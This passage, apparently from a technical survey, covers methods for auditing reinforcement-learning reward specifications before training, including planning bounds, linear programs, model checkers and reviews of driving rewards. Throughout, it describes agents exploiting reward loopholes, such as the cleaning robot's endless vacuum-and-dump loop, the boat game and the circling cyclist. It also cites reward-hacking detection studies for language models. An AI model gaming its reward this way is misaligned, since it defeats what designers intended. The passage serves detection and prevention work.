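In the worst case, neither happens quickly. Speck proves that deciding whether a plan within the budget can reach a given utility is PSPACE-complete, and most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than any problem in NP. In *Finding Optimal Cost-Bounded Plan Reductions*, Del Toro, Fuentetaja and García-Olaya (2026) show that even a very restricted version, choosing which steps of a finished plan to keep to get the most utility within a budget, is NP-complete. In their proof, each step's cost and utility are the same whole number, so reaching a utility of T within a budget of T means finding a set of these numbers that adds up to exactly T.

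Similar bounds exist for problems with uncertain outcomes. *Efficient Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2013) describes a planner that keeps an upper bound on the expected utility of each partial plan and adds detail to the plan to lower the bound. The bound falls if the planner can show that good outcomes are less likely, or bad outcomes more likely, than it had assumed.

### Abstractions

An abstraction merges states that differ only in details the auditor chooses to ignore, and allows every move possible from any of the merged states. The merged problem is smaller but loses no real plan, so its best value is an upper bound on the reward of any real plan. Mirkis and Domshlak began studying such bounds for oversubscription planning in *Abstractions for Oversubscription Planning* (2013), and their 2015 paper develops ways to add up the results of several abstractions.

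Adding up the bounds from several abstractions is difficult because one action may matter to more than one of them. In the truck problem, one abstraction could ignore the first package and another could ignore the second. If both had the full budget of 4, each would allow its remaining package to be delivered, and the total would be 2. Domshlak and Mirkis divide the costs, the values and the budget among the abstractions. We can assign half the cost of each drive to each abstraction, so that a delivery costs 0.5 + 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 3 in either one. A budget of 4 then covers only one delivery however we divide it, and the bound is 1, which is exact. Finding the best way to divide the budget resembles the knapsack problem of packing the most valuable items under a weight limit.

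For the cleaning robot, the upper limit on reward depends on which detail the auditor ignores. An abstraction that treats dirt on the floor and dirt in the bag as the same state gives a limit of 31, because the robot can always vacuum. An abstraction that keeps them apart gives 22. So an abstraction has to preserve whatever limits how often the agent can collect a reward, and an auditor who hasn't noticed the loophole may not know what that limiting factor is.

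### Quantities such as charge and score

Rewards often depend on quantities, such as battery charge, as well as on facts. Hoffmann extends the delete relaxation to numbers by ignoring every decrease, so a battery never runs down.

Ignoring decreases is valid only if a higher number is never worse, a condition Hoffmann calls monotonicity. For example, suppose x starts at 0, the goal is x < 0, and the only action lowers x by 1. One step solves the real problem, but the relaxed problem has no solution because it ignores that action's effect, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that the goal is unreachable. If the conditions and effects are linear, Hoffmann can rewrite the problem so that higher is always better, for instance by tracking −x as well as x.

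Some planning shortcuts are useless for bounding a reward. For example, a planner can quickly check whether a numeric goal is reachable by treating a number as infinite as soon as some action can increase it. If that number is the agent's score, any reward the agent can collect repeatedly makes the bound infinite. The bound is also infinite if the auditor models the robot's 8-step limit as a counter that goes down with each action, because the relaxation ignores the decrease and the robot never runs out of steps. To get a finite bound, the auditor has to keep the limit outside the relaxed part of the problem, as with the rule about docking.

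Other actions have a continuous setting, such as an angle or a volume of water. *Subgoaling Relaxation-based Heuristics for Numeric Planning with Infinite Actions* (Aso-Mollar, Aineto and colleagues, 2025) replaces each such action with a few fixed actions that have the most extreme effects. In the paper's example, an action has two settings, u₁ between 0 and 4 and u₂ between 3 and 5. It changes x by 2u₁ + u₂, which lies between 3 and 13, and y by u₁ − 3u₂, which lies between −15 and −5. The simplified problem has four actions, one for each combination of the extreme changes to x and y.

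One of the four raises x by 13 and lowers y by only 5. No real setting does both, because the first effect requires u₂ = 5 and the second u₂ = 3. Impossible combinations like this are a typical source of slack in a bound. Aso-Mollar and colleagues prove that, for the class of problems they consider, the relaxed version has a solution if the original does.

### Counting how often each action happens

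The delete relaxation fails on the cleaning robot because it leaves out that vacuuming uses up the dirt. An auditor can account for this by counting how often each action happens, without working out the order of the actions.

Benton, van den Briel and Kambhampati (2007), in *Finding Admissible Bounds for Over-subscription Planning Problems*, do this with a balance equation for each fact. A plan can't delete a fact more often than the fact becomes true. For "dirt on floor", which is true at the start, this means

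1 + dumps = vacuums + (1 if there is dirt on the floor at the end)

so the number of vacuums is at most 1 plus the number of dumps. Let v, d and k be the numbers of vacuums, dumps and docks. The auditor maximises 3v + 10k subject to

- v ≤ 1 + d
- v + d + k ≤ 8
- k ≤ 1

and none of the numbers can be negative. The return is a weighted sum of the counts, as it was a weighted sum of visit frequencies in the argument of Skalse and colleagues, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. Every real plan satisfies all three constraints, so the result is an upper bound. It is 22, the true maximum, with v = 4, d = 3 and k = 1.

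A linear program also comes with a short proof that anyone can check without trusting the software. Write the first constraint as v − d ≤ 1 and multiply it by 1.5. Multiply the second by 1.5 and the third by 8.5. Adding up the results gives

3v + 10k ≤ 1.5 + 12 + 8.5 = 22

Because the program allows fractions, its bound can be higher than the true maximum. With 9 steps instead of 8, its best answer is 4.5 vacuums and 3.5 dumps, for a return of 23.5, but the robot can't perform half an action, and the true maximum is still 22. Requiring whole numbers turns the linear program into an integer program, which gives 22 but can take much longer to solve. In general, the linear program's bound is at least as high as the integer program's, which is at least as high as the true optimum.

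Benton and colleagues tested the linear and integer programs on planning-competition problems, to which they had added costs and utilities. They knew the true optimum for 14 of the 60 problems, and on those they compared the programs' bounds with an older bound based on h_max. In the first air-travel problem, the h_max bound was 69.7 per cent too high, while both programs were exact. But the linear program did worse than the h_max bound in 10 of the 14 problems. The integer program did best in all 14 and was exact in six. Its largest error was about 13 per cent, a bound of 53,954 for a true optimum of 47,888. These 14 are probably favourable cases, because a planner could solve them all to optimality, and an auditor most needs a bound when that is impossible.

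The main weakness of counting is that it ignores order, so it can include loops the agent can't enter. Suppose the robot earns 3 whenever it moves between two upstairs rooms but can't climb stairs. Moves into each upstairs room balance moves out of it, so the counts satisfy the equations even though the robot is always downstairs. Benton and colleagues found this weakness in seven other rover problems, where the aim was to minimise a penalty, so the programs gave lower bounds. The integer program's bounds were 19 to 43 per cent too low, and the linear program's were always zero.

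The auditor can use the relaxed planning graph to remove some of these loops. "Robot upstairs" never appears in the graph's layers, so the auditor can delete the upstairs moves before counting. Hoffmann's planner discards unreachable actions in the same way. If the robot can climb the stairs but incurs a large penalty for doing so, the graph keeps the upstairs moves, and the program may count them without counting the climb. The auditor then has to add a constraint, such as at most 8 upstairs moves per climb.

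### Comparing the bounds with and without the loophole

Two changes to the cleaning robot show how well each method distinguishes a real loophole from a harmless reward. In the first, the designer removes the dump action. In the second, the robot can still dump but loses 4 reward each time. The intended plan earns 13 in every version.

| Version | Plans covered | True maximum | Delete relaxation | Counting bound |
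|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump is free | all plans | 22 | 31 | 22 |
| No dump | all plans | 13 | 31 | 13 |
| Dump costs 4 | plans that dump | 12 | 24 | 12 |

When dump is free, both bounds exceed 13, and a search would confirm that there is a loophole.

When there is no dump, the delete relaxation still gives 31, which is a false alarm. The counting bound is 13, the same as the intended return, so no plan can earn more than the intended one. Only a plan with one vacuum and one dock can reach 13, and since docking comes last, that is the intended plan. Every other plan earns at most 10, so the auditor has a certificate that no unintended plan matches the intended return.

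When dumping carries a penalty of 4, each dump allows one more vacuum, which earns only 3, so the best plan that dumps does so once and earns 3 − 4 + 3 + 10 = 12. Counting also gives 12. Plans that never dump are the same as in the previous version, so every unwanted plan earns less than 13 and the auditor again has a certificate. The relaxed problem allows a return of 6 × 3 − 4 + 10 = 24, because the robot needs to dump only once to count as dumping and can spend its other steps on six vacuums and a dock.

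The false alarm gets worse with longer episodes. With 100 steps and no dump action, the delete relaxation gives 99 × 3 + 10 = 307, but the true maximum is still 13. The relaxed agent can repeat any rewarded action with reachable preconditions until the episode ends. Most rewards in reinforcement learning accumulate over time, so the delete relaxation will flag almost any of them, whether or not there is a loophole.

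The boat game is an example of this with a reward that someone actually designed. In the relaxed game, a boat that enters an arrow tile also stays in the cell it came from, so it can enter the tile again on the next step. The resulting bound is close to 200, the crude bound that ignores the layout of the board. Penalising the boat for backing off an arrow tile doesn't lower the relaxed bound, because the relaxed boat never has to back off. The bound of −88 for the repaired game came from counting rather than relaxed planning.

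To make a bound informative again, the auditor has to put back the constraints that limit repetition. The most useful is a balance constraint for each fact that a rewarded action uses up, such as the presence of dirt. The costs of the actions that restore those facts matter only when the balance constraint is included, because otherwise the agent has no reason to take those actions. Limits on time and on one-time actions must not be relaxed.

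If this isn't enough, the auditor can also restore the order of the actions. Del Toro and colleagues write an integer program with a variable for each fact and each action at each step. One constraint makes a fact false after an action deletes it. Without that constraint, the program becomes the delete relaxation again, so an auditor could also drop it for only some facts. For the robot, a program like this with all its constraints would give 22 and the order of the actions, but the number of variables quickly becomes unmanageable in a large environment with long episodes.

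All these methods require a model written in terms of facts and actions. If the auditor instead has a table of states and transition probabilities, a linear program over occupancy measures also gives an upper limit on reward.

### Use in audits of reward specifications

No published study appears to use relaxed planning bounds of this kind to audit a reward specification. One could exist under another name, since researchers in planning and in reward hacking use different terms.

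The most closely related methods search for bad behaviour or measure it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) detects reward hacking before deployment by synthesising behaviour that a learned reward model scores highly. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit a reward model and another to detect the exploits. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants hacks in environments so that a program can record whenever a language model uses one. None of these methods gives an upper limit on the reward from an undiscovered exploit.

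Such studies may be lacking because planning researchers take the utilities as given and use the bound to guide a search or judge a plan. Benton and colleagues give the example of a traveller who values visiting Metropolis at 500 and Capital City at 100, and has a plan to visit both at a cost of 550, for a net benefit of 50. An upper bound of 300 would give the traveller a reason to keep looking for a better plan. An auditor with the same two numbers would want to know whether the designer would accept a plan that earns more than 50.

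## Exact searches for offending plans in small, fully known models

The upper bounds from relaxed planning can be far too high. If an auditor can list every state and the probability of every transition, a linear program gives the best possible return exactly, even when outcomes depend on chance.

### A linear program over occupancy measures

The program's variables, x(s, a), are the discounted visit frequencies that make up a policy's occupancy measure. The auditor maximises the return

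Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to one balance equation for each state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = [1 if s is the starting state, otherwise 0] + γ Σ x(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s)

where no x(s, a) can be negative. The equation requires the visits to a state to equal the starts there plus the discounted arrivals from other visits.

Any solution can be converted back into a policy by dividing x(s, a) by the total visits to s, which gives the probability that the policy takes action a in s. The program therefore covers every policy and nothing else, so its best value is exactly the best value any policy can achieve. For episodes of fixed length, *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) states that a solution within ε of the best corresponds to a policy within ε of the best, and vice versa.

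Counting actions without their order let the cleaning robot collect reward upstairs without ever climbing the stairs. Discounting prevents this. If the robot can't get upstairs, every upstairs visit must follow another upstairs visit, and each step multiplies the discounted total of upstairs visits by γ. That total is then at most γ times itself, and since γ is less than 1, it must be zero.

Take the same robot with its original rewards (3 for vacuuming, 0 for dumping and 10 for docking), but with no step limit and a discount of 0.8. Let v and d be the discounted numbers of vacuums and dumps, and let f and b be the discounted numbers of docks with the dirt on the floor and in the bag. The program maximises 3v + 10f + 10b subject to

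- v + f = 1 + 0.8d
- d + b = 0.8v

The solution is v = 1 and b = 0.8, for a return of 11. This is the intended plan.

A second linear program, the dual, gives each state a value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) describes both programs. Here the values are 11 with the dirt on the floor and 10 with the dirt in the bag. For each action, we add the immediate reward to 0.8 times the value of the next state. Vacuuming gives 3 + 8 = 11, docking gives 10 in either state, and dumping gives 8.8. None of these totals exceeds the value of the state where the robot takes the action, so no policy can earn more than the value of its starting state, which is at most 11.

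### Rewarding loops

A higher discount changes the answer. Once the dirt is in the bag, the robot can dock for 10 or keep dumping and vacuuming forever, which earns

3γ + 3γ³ + 3γ⁵ + … = 3γ / (1 − γ²)

Looping and docking earn the same return when γ is about 0.861. Above that, looping earns more. At 0.9, the program gives 15.8 for looping, against 12 for the intended plan. At 0.99, the reward for docking would have to exceed 149 to make the robot stop looping.

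Low discounts cause a different fault. Docking immediately earns 10, while vacuuming first earns 3 + 10γ, so at discounts below 0.7 the optimal plan is to dock without cleaning. The reward specification works as intended only for discounts between 0.7 and 0.861, so an auditor has to use the discount the agent will be trained with.

Without a discount or a time limit, the loop's return is infinite and the program has no finite answer. The auditor can instead look for end components, which are sets of states and actions that an agent can stay within forever. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) describes how to find the largest ones by graph analysis. The auditor can then compute the best average reward per step inside each component.

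Repeatedly vacuuming and dumping earns the robot an average reward of 1.5 per step, so the loop eventually earns more than any fixed reward for docking. If each dump carries a penalty of 4, the average is −0.5 and the loop is harmless. Linear programming can compute such averages in polynomial time, but according to *Value Iteration for Long-run Average Reward in Markov Decision Processes* (2017), it is slow in practice and doesn't scale to larger models.

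A loop with a positive average reward isn't necessarily a fault, so the auditor still has to look at what the agent does in it. In the original boat game, moving back and forth on one arrow tile averages 0.5 per step, but so does sailing laps, which is the intended behavior.

### Misspecification as a broken expectation

In *Expectation Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan use the occupancy program to infer from a written reward what its designer wanted. They keep two models of the environment, one for what the designer believes and one for what the robot can do. An expectation is a limit on how often a policy visits certain states. For example, the designer may want the robot never to enter a puddle, or to have some chance of reaching the goal.

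The human accepts a reward function if, in the human's model, every policy they think the robot might choose meets their expectations. The reward function is misspecified if, in the robot's model, at least one optimal policy breaks at least one expectation. This is true even if that policy only ties for the highest reward with one that meets every expectation, as in the boat game.

The robot doesn't know the expectations, but it can narrow them down by assuming that the human considered all the optimal policies. If one of those policies visits a state, the human can't have wanted to forbid that state, since they would then have rejected the reward. The method therefore tests each state with two programs, both in the human's model:

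- To find states that may be forbidden, the program fixes the return at its optimum and maximises visits to the state. If the maximum is zero, the state may be forbidden.
- To find states that may be goals, the program fixes the return at its optimum and requires zero visits to the state. If there is no solution, every optimal policy visits the state, so it may be a goal.

The resulting lists contain every state that the human wants the robot to avoid or visit, along with others that the human doesn't care about.

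Another program then switches to the robot's model and searches for a policy that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the states that may be forbidden. It can break these requirements at a cost, and the ones it breaks determine which states the robot asks about. If the human confirms a requirement, it becomes strict, and otherwise the robot drops it. The process repeats until a policy meets all the remaining requirements, the program has no solution, or there is nothing left to ask. (As published, the constraint for a goal state requires only that visits be at least zero, which is always true. Anyone reusing the program should set a small positive minimum.)

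Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that sometimes no reward function works in both models. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the human believes the reverse. Any reward the human would accept makes the robot press the wrong switch. They conclude that this rules out methods that look for one true reward, such as Inverse Reward Design.

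The example depends on the designer being unable to reward arrival in an end state. Rewards in this model attach to actions, and the agent takes no action in an end state, so the designer can only reward pressing a switch. A reward for arriving in the safe state would work in both models. The theorem is therefore partly an argument for rewarding outcomes instead of the actions a designer expects to lead to them.

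### Results on grid worlds

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the method on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The human's model always contained some error, such as omitting a moving walkway or misplacing obstacles. The table gives averages for the largest grid of each kind. The last column is for a simplified version of Inverse Reward Design, which treats the written reward as evidence about the true one.

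| Domain | Grid | Questions asked | Time (seconds) | Expectations broken by the simplified baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

The method needed few questions compared with the number of cells. If the answers are correct, it is guaranteed not to choose a policy that breaks an expectation. In the tests, the answers came from the true list of expectations, not from people.

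The baselines are not very informative. Minimax-regret querying solved no problem within the 30-minute limit because it has to calculate an exponential number of policies. The simplified Inverse Reward Design took less than a second, but it could not ask questions, and it used the two lists of candidate states in place of its usual inference. That it broke expectations mostly shows that asking people helps.

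Running time also grew quickly. In the four-rooms domain, enlarging the grid from 7 × 7 to 12 × 12 roughly tripled the number of cells but raised the time from 13 to 225 seconds.

### Adapting the program to an audit

An auditor can adapt the test for forbidden states to look for unintended high-reward plans. This adaptation is not something that Mechergui and Sreedharan tested. It makes two changes. The transition probabilities come from the agent's model instead of the human's, and the return only has to be within a tolerance ε of the optimum V*, since a trained agent may not find the very best policy. For an unwanted state u, the auditor maximises

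Σₐ x(u, a)

subject to the balance equations and

Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) ≥ V* − ε

If the auditor knows the intended return I, that value can replace V* − ε. The same program works for an unwanted action, such as dumping.

With a discount of 0.9 and no tolerance for suboptimal policies, the robot's maximum is 4.7 discounted dumps, and the solution gives a policy that reaches it by looping forever. With a discount of 0.8, the maximum is zero, so no optimal policy dumps.

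A positive tolerance makes the result harder to interpret because a policy can act at random. With a discount factor of 0.8, each discounted dump lowers the return by 10 − 8.8 = 1.2. A tolerance of 0.6 therefore allows an average of 0.5 discounted dumps, which the robot can reach by dumping only some of the time. A robot that is certain to dump exceeds this tolerance, because its first dump comes on the second step, counts as 0.8, and lowers the return by 0.96. Any positive tolerance allows some chance of visiting any reachable state, so the maximum is always above zero and the auditor has to check how large it is.

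It may be clearer to reverse the program and maximise the return subject to a minimum number of visits to the unwanted state. This gives U(B) exactly, where B is the set of policies that meet that minimum. For a robot that makes at least 0.8 discounted dumps, U(B) is 11 − 0.96 = 10.04, which is below the intended return of 11.

### Model checkers and two-sided bounds

Probabilistic model checkers, such as the widely used programs PRISM and Storm, can already solve problems of this kind. Given a model, they compute the highest or lowest probability of an event, or the highest or lowest expected reward, over all policies.

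*Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* (Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker, 2012) defines a query with the same form as the audit. The query can maximise the probability of reaching a state among policies whose expected reward is above a threshold. The method repeatedly maximises weighted sums of this probability and the expected reward, instead of solving one large linear program. It ran up to 150 times faster than the linear program and handled models more than ten times as large. It also traces the whole trade-off curve, which would show an auditor how much return an agent gives up for a higher chance of reaching the unwanted state. The method requires total rewards to be finite, so the auditor has to either find any loops that earn reward forever before running it or set a time limit.

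*The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) describes support for such queries. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz, 2024) extends the linear programs so that the result comes with a proof others can check and with diagnostic evidence, such as a policy.

Model checkers mostly rely on value iteration, which starts with a rough estimate for each state and repeatedly updates it using the estimates for the next states. Many implementations stop once the updates become small, but the remaining updates can still add up. With a discount of 0.99, stopping at an update of 0.01 can leave an error of almost 1. If the estimates started at zero, the result is too low, and an auditor who used it as an upper bound could issue a false certificate. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) gives an example in which both PRISM and Storm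 returned an imprecise probability despite a requested precision of 10⁻⁶.

Interval iteration fixes this by updating a lower and an upper estimate together. As *Correct Probabilistic Model Checking with Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2021) explains, the true value always lies between the two, and the algorithm stops when the relative gap is small enough, often 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁶. Loops need special treatment here too, because two states that lead to each other without reward can keep each other's upper estimates too high. The algorithm prevents this by merging each such loop into a single state beforehand.

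Software errors can still make the bounds wrong. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list bugs, unsound algorithms, rounding and faulty third-party solvers as causes. They propose a proof that a separate, formally verified program can check. For an upper bound on reward, the proof includes a value for each state, like the 11 and 10 for the robot, that no action can exceed. Because these rewards are not discounted, the proof also includes a second number for each state, which rules out false proofs caused by loops.

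Ordinary rounding invalidated many of the proofs from standard interval iteration. Rounding upper estimates up and lower estimates down helped, as did smoothing the updates. Chatterjee and colleagues certified 396 of 447 test problems with at least one of their two best methods. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, but those with more than 10 million usually exceeded the time limit. The method requires non-negative rewards, so an auditor would have to rewrite any specification that includes penalties.

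No published study appears to use these tools to audit a reward specification before training. A related study, *On Assessing The Safety of Reinforcement Learning algorithms Using Formal Methods* (2021), extracts a model of a trained agent's behaviour and checks its safety. An agent can pass such a check because it failed to find a loophole in the reward specification.

### Listing the best plans

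An auditor who can't name an unwanted state can ask a planner for a list of high-reward plans and read them. Top-k planning returns the k lowest-cost plans, so with k = 1 it is ordinary optimal planning. *Unifying and Certifying Top-Quality Planning* (2024) also defines top-quality planning, which returns every plan up to a given cost. An auditor who converts rewards into costs can use it to list every plan that earns at least I.

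In the original cleaning task, with 8 steps and no discount, seven plans earn at least 13. One is the intended plan, and the highest-earning is the loop that earns 22. Another is to vacuum, dump and dock, which earns exactly 13 but leaves the dirt on the floor. A search for the highest return would not find this plan, and the plan would still earn 13 after a repair that rewards only the first vacuuming.

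One way to produce the list is to find the best plan, rewrite the problem to exclude that plan, and solve the problem again. *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026) describes planners that do this, but uses a different planner, SymK, which explores sets of states together. The paper describes SymK as the state of the art.

Speck points out that there can be infinitely many plans if they may revisit states, and that a zero-cost loop can create infinitely many optimal ones. Loopless top-quality planning avoids this by leaving out plans that revisit a state. That would be a mistake in a reward audit because it would remove the 22-point plan. Another version treats plans as equivalent if they contain the same actions in a different order. It keeps the loops but can hide a fault that depends only on action order.

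*Visualizations for an Explainable Planning Agent* (2017) presents an interface that shows people several of the best plans, because their reactions can reveal preferences that are hard to write down. The interface was meant to help people make decisions, but an auditor also needs to learn such preferences from a designer. No published reward audit appears to use top-k planning.

### Why repair can be harder than detection

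A designer who finds a fault in a reward may still not know how best to fix it. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) study a designer who knows which actions are inadmissible in each state. The designer wants the smallest change to the reward that makes every nearly optimal deterministic policy avoid those actions in the states it visits.

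They prove that this is NP-hard, even if the designer accepts an approximate answer. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to guarantee a change within a factor of

√((|S| · |A|)^(1 − p))

of the smallest one, where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. The difficulty is that there can be exponentially many admissible policies, and the designer has to work out which of them is cheapest to make optimal. If the designer has already chosen one policy, the problem can be much easier. It is also easy if actions don't affect which state comes next, because the designer can then adjust each state's rewards separately.

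The result concerns the smallest change. A designer who doesn't mind large changes can put a huge penalty on every inadmissible action. For the cleaning robot, even the smallest penalty on dumping is easy to find. With a discount factor of 0.9, a robot with dirt in its bag gets a value of 10.8 from dumping once more and then docking, and 10 from docking immediately. Any penalty above 0.8 per dump therefore stops the loop.

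Detection is easier in theory, because the auditor can solve one linear program for each inadmissible action. *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (2013) confirms that these programs can be solved in polynomial time, but calls this "not particularly comforting" because the algorithms with that guarantee were impractical for most problems.

### Uncertain probabilities and missing actions

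With a complete model, exact search avoids the delete relaxation's false alarms, because whenever the best unwanted return is at or above I, some policy achieves it. But small errors in the model can reverse the result.

If dumping sometimes fails and leaves the dirt in the bag, then with a discount factor of 0.9 the loop is worthwhile only when dumping works more than about 56 per cent of the time. An auditor who assumes a 50 per cent success rate will therefore certify the reward, while one who assumes 60 per cent will find a loophole.

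An interval model can represent a probability that the auditor knows only to be between 40 and 70 per cent. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives an algorithm for such models, but it assumes the probabilities worst for the agent. Here that is 40 per cent, at which the loop gives the agent no advantage. An auditor needs the probabilities best for the agent, since these give the highest return the reward could allow. At 70 per cent the optimum is 13.4, above the intended return of 12, so the auditor can't issue a certificate.

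Listing all the states is often impossible. An environment described by 24 independent yes-or-no facts has more than 16 million states, which is beyond what Chatterjee and colleagues could usually certify.

Intervals also don't help with actions the auditor has left out. Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that both the human's and the robot's models are known in advance. If the auditor's model omits the robot's ability to empty its bag, the linear program gives 12 at a discount of 0.9, the same value as the intended plan, and a formally verified checker would accept the proof.

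## Reviews and experiments on hand-written reward functions

An exact search needs a complete model of the environment, and nobody has one for public roads. A reviewer can still read the reward formula, calculate the reward for a few imagined drives, and judge whether the results make sense. Knox and colleagues developed eight checks for this kind of review and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to the authors for missing information. A reward function that fails any of the first four checks has a fault, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

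### Four checks that identify faults

The first check is for unsafe shaping. Shaping is extra reward for behaviour that the designer expects to help, such as staying in the middle of the lane, rather than for an outcome, such as arriving. A shaped reward passes only if the designer used a method known to be safe or can argue convincingly that the extra reward does no harm. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping. One penalised changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Knox and colleagues studied eight of the 13 in detail, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe.

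The second check compares the returns of two trajectories with an obvious ranking. Knox and colleagues imagined one car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and another that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine papers, and in seven of them the crashing car had the higher return. One of the seven was about a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The table gives four of the nine.

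| Driving task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Arrive safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Town driving with a motion planner | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 |
| Turning at an intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for wrecking the car completely, so driving 0.02 millimetres offsets the penalty. In the motion-planner task, a collision deducts 50 points, but standing still until time runs out deducts thousands because the car never reaches its desired speed.

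Arriving safely earns the most in every row, so the crash isn't a witness. But the crash does form an inverted pair with staying parked, which matters for an agent that can't yet arrive reliably. In the first three tasks, such an agent earns more by driving and crashing than by refusing to drive.

The third check measures how much risk a reward accepts. It finds the probability p of arriving safely at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

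G(parked) = p · G(arrive) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

The intersection task passed the second check, so it is a good test of the third. Its reward is 1 for arriving, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful trip covers 20 metres in 4 seconds, and that a parked car waits out the 20-second limit. Arriving then earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, crashing halfway earns −10 − 0.1 = −10.1, and waiting earns −1. This gives

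−1 = 0.8p − 10.1(1 − p)

so p = 9.1 / 10.9, or about 0.835. The reward therefore favours driving even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash, which is about one crash every 110 metres. By the same arithmetic, a reward that accepted only one crash per 2,000 kilometres would need a collision penalty of about 180,000 instead of 10.

A car could crash 2,000 times as often as the paper's rough estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable under even the most cautious of the nine reward functions.

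Knox and colleagues accept that a huge penalty can teach an inexperienced agent to stay parked forever, which a designer might raise as an objection. To avoid this while keeping the right penalty in the true reward, they suggest starting from a reasonably good policy, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves.

Their estimates leave out discounting, although nearly all the papers used it in training. Several used a discount factor of 0.99 and steps of 0.1 seconds, so a penalty 30 seconds away counted for only 5 per cent of its value. The agents in those papers therefore had even less reason to avoid a distant crash than the estimates imply.

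The fourth check looks for loopholes in what a trained agent does, so it can't be done before training. If the agent repeatedly misbehaves in the same way, the reviewer checks whether that behavior increases its reward. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already noticed the worst ones and adjusted the rewards. Knox and colleagues did find a mild loophole in the racing game, where the reward kept the car in the middle of the track even when another line was faster.

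### Four checks that only warn

A reward function may omit something that people care about. If the reward for a self-driving car includes progress but not passenger comfort, the car may accelerate and brake harshly. A reward function can also count the same thing twice. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both cover damage to the car, which makes the total penalty for damage hard to determine.

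Another warning sign is trial-and-error design, in which the designer trains an agent, watches it, changes the reward and repeats. All eight groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had worked this way. Trial and error is legitimate if the designer learns something new about what they want from watching the agent, but it is riskier if they are only looking for reward values that make one agent learn well.

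The last check is whether the designer has written down the whole problem, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Only one of the ten papers specified all of this thoroughly. These details can change which plan is best. For example, the cleaning robot's best plan is to dock without cleaning when the discount factor is low and to loop forever when it is high.

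### Why shaping creates loops

In a 1998 case, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for getting closer to a goal, and it learned to ride in circles. If a cyclist earns a reward of 1 for each metre it gets closer to a distant goal and loses nothing for moving away, each lap of a circle 10 metres across earns about 10, so it can keep earning reward without reaching the goal.

The remedy is to take the credit back when the agent undoes its progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, show how to do this exactly. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, such as minus the distance to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns an extra

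γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole plan with T steps, the discounted extras add up to

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because each potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential is the same for every plan. If every final state has a potential of zero, shaping changes all returns by the same amount and can't change which policy is best. The same holds for tasks that never end, provided the discount is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.

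The γ in the formula is easy to forget. Suppose an agent moves back and forth between states with potentials of 0 and 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the designer rewards the plain difference in potential, the agent receives 1 for the first move and loses 1 for the second, which is discounted to 0.9. The agent gains 0.1 on the first round trip and a smaller amount on each later one. With the correct formula, it receives 0.9 for the first move and loses 0.9 for the second after discounting, so it gains nothing from the round trip.

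Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a bad policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment. The course notes *Reward Shaping* point out that this proof assumes complete transition dynamics, so a bonus of another kind can still be harmless in a particular task.

Potential-based shaping preserves the optimal behavior under the original reward, so it can't correct that reward's faults. Suppose the cleaning robot's true reward is 10 for docking and nothing for cleaning, and the designer adds a potential of 3 while the dirt is in the bag. With no discount, the robot gains 3 for vacuuming and loses 3 when it docks, so it earns 10 whether or not it cleans. A designer who wants a clean floor has to include cleaning in the true reward. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for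 several learning algorithms, such shaping has the same effect as changing the agent's initial estimates of how good each action is, so it can guide learning without changing the goal.

### What happens when experts tune rewards

Knox and colleagues knew of no research on the consequences of designing rewards by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, then ran a controlled study that imitated how expert practitioners usually design rewards. They found evidence of overfitting, meaning that a reward can work well in the setup used to tune it and worse elsewhere. An auditor should therefore be wary of a reward when the only evidence for it is that one agent learned well from it.

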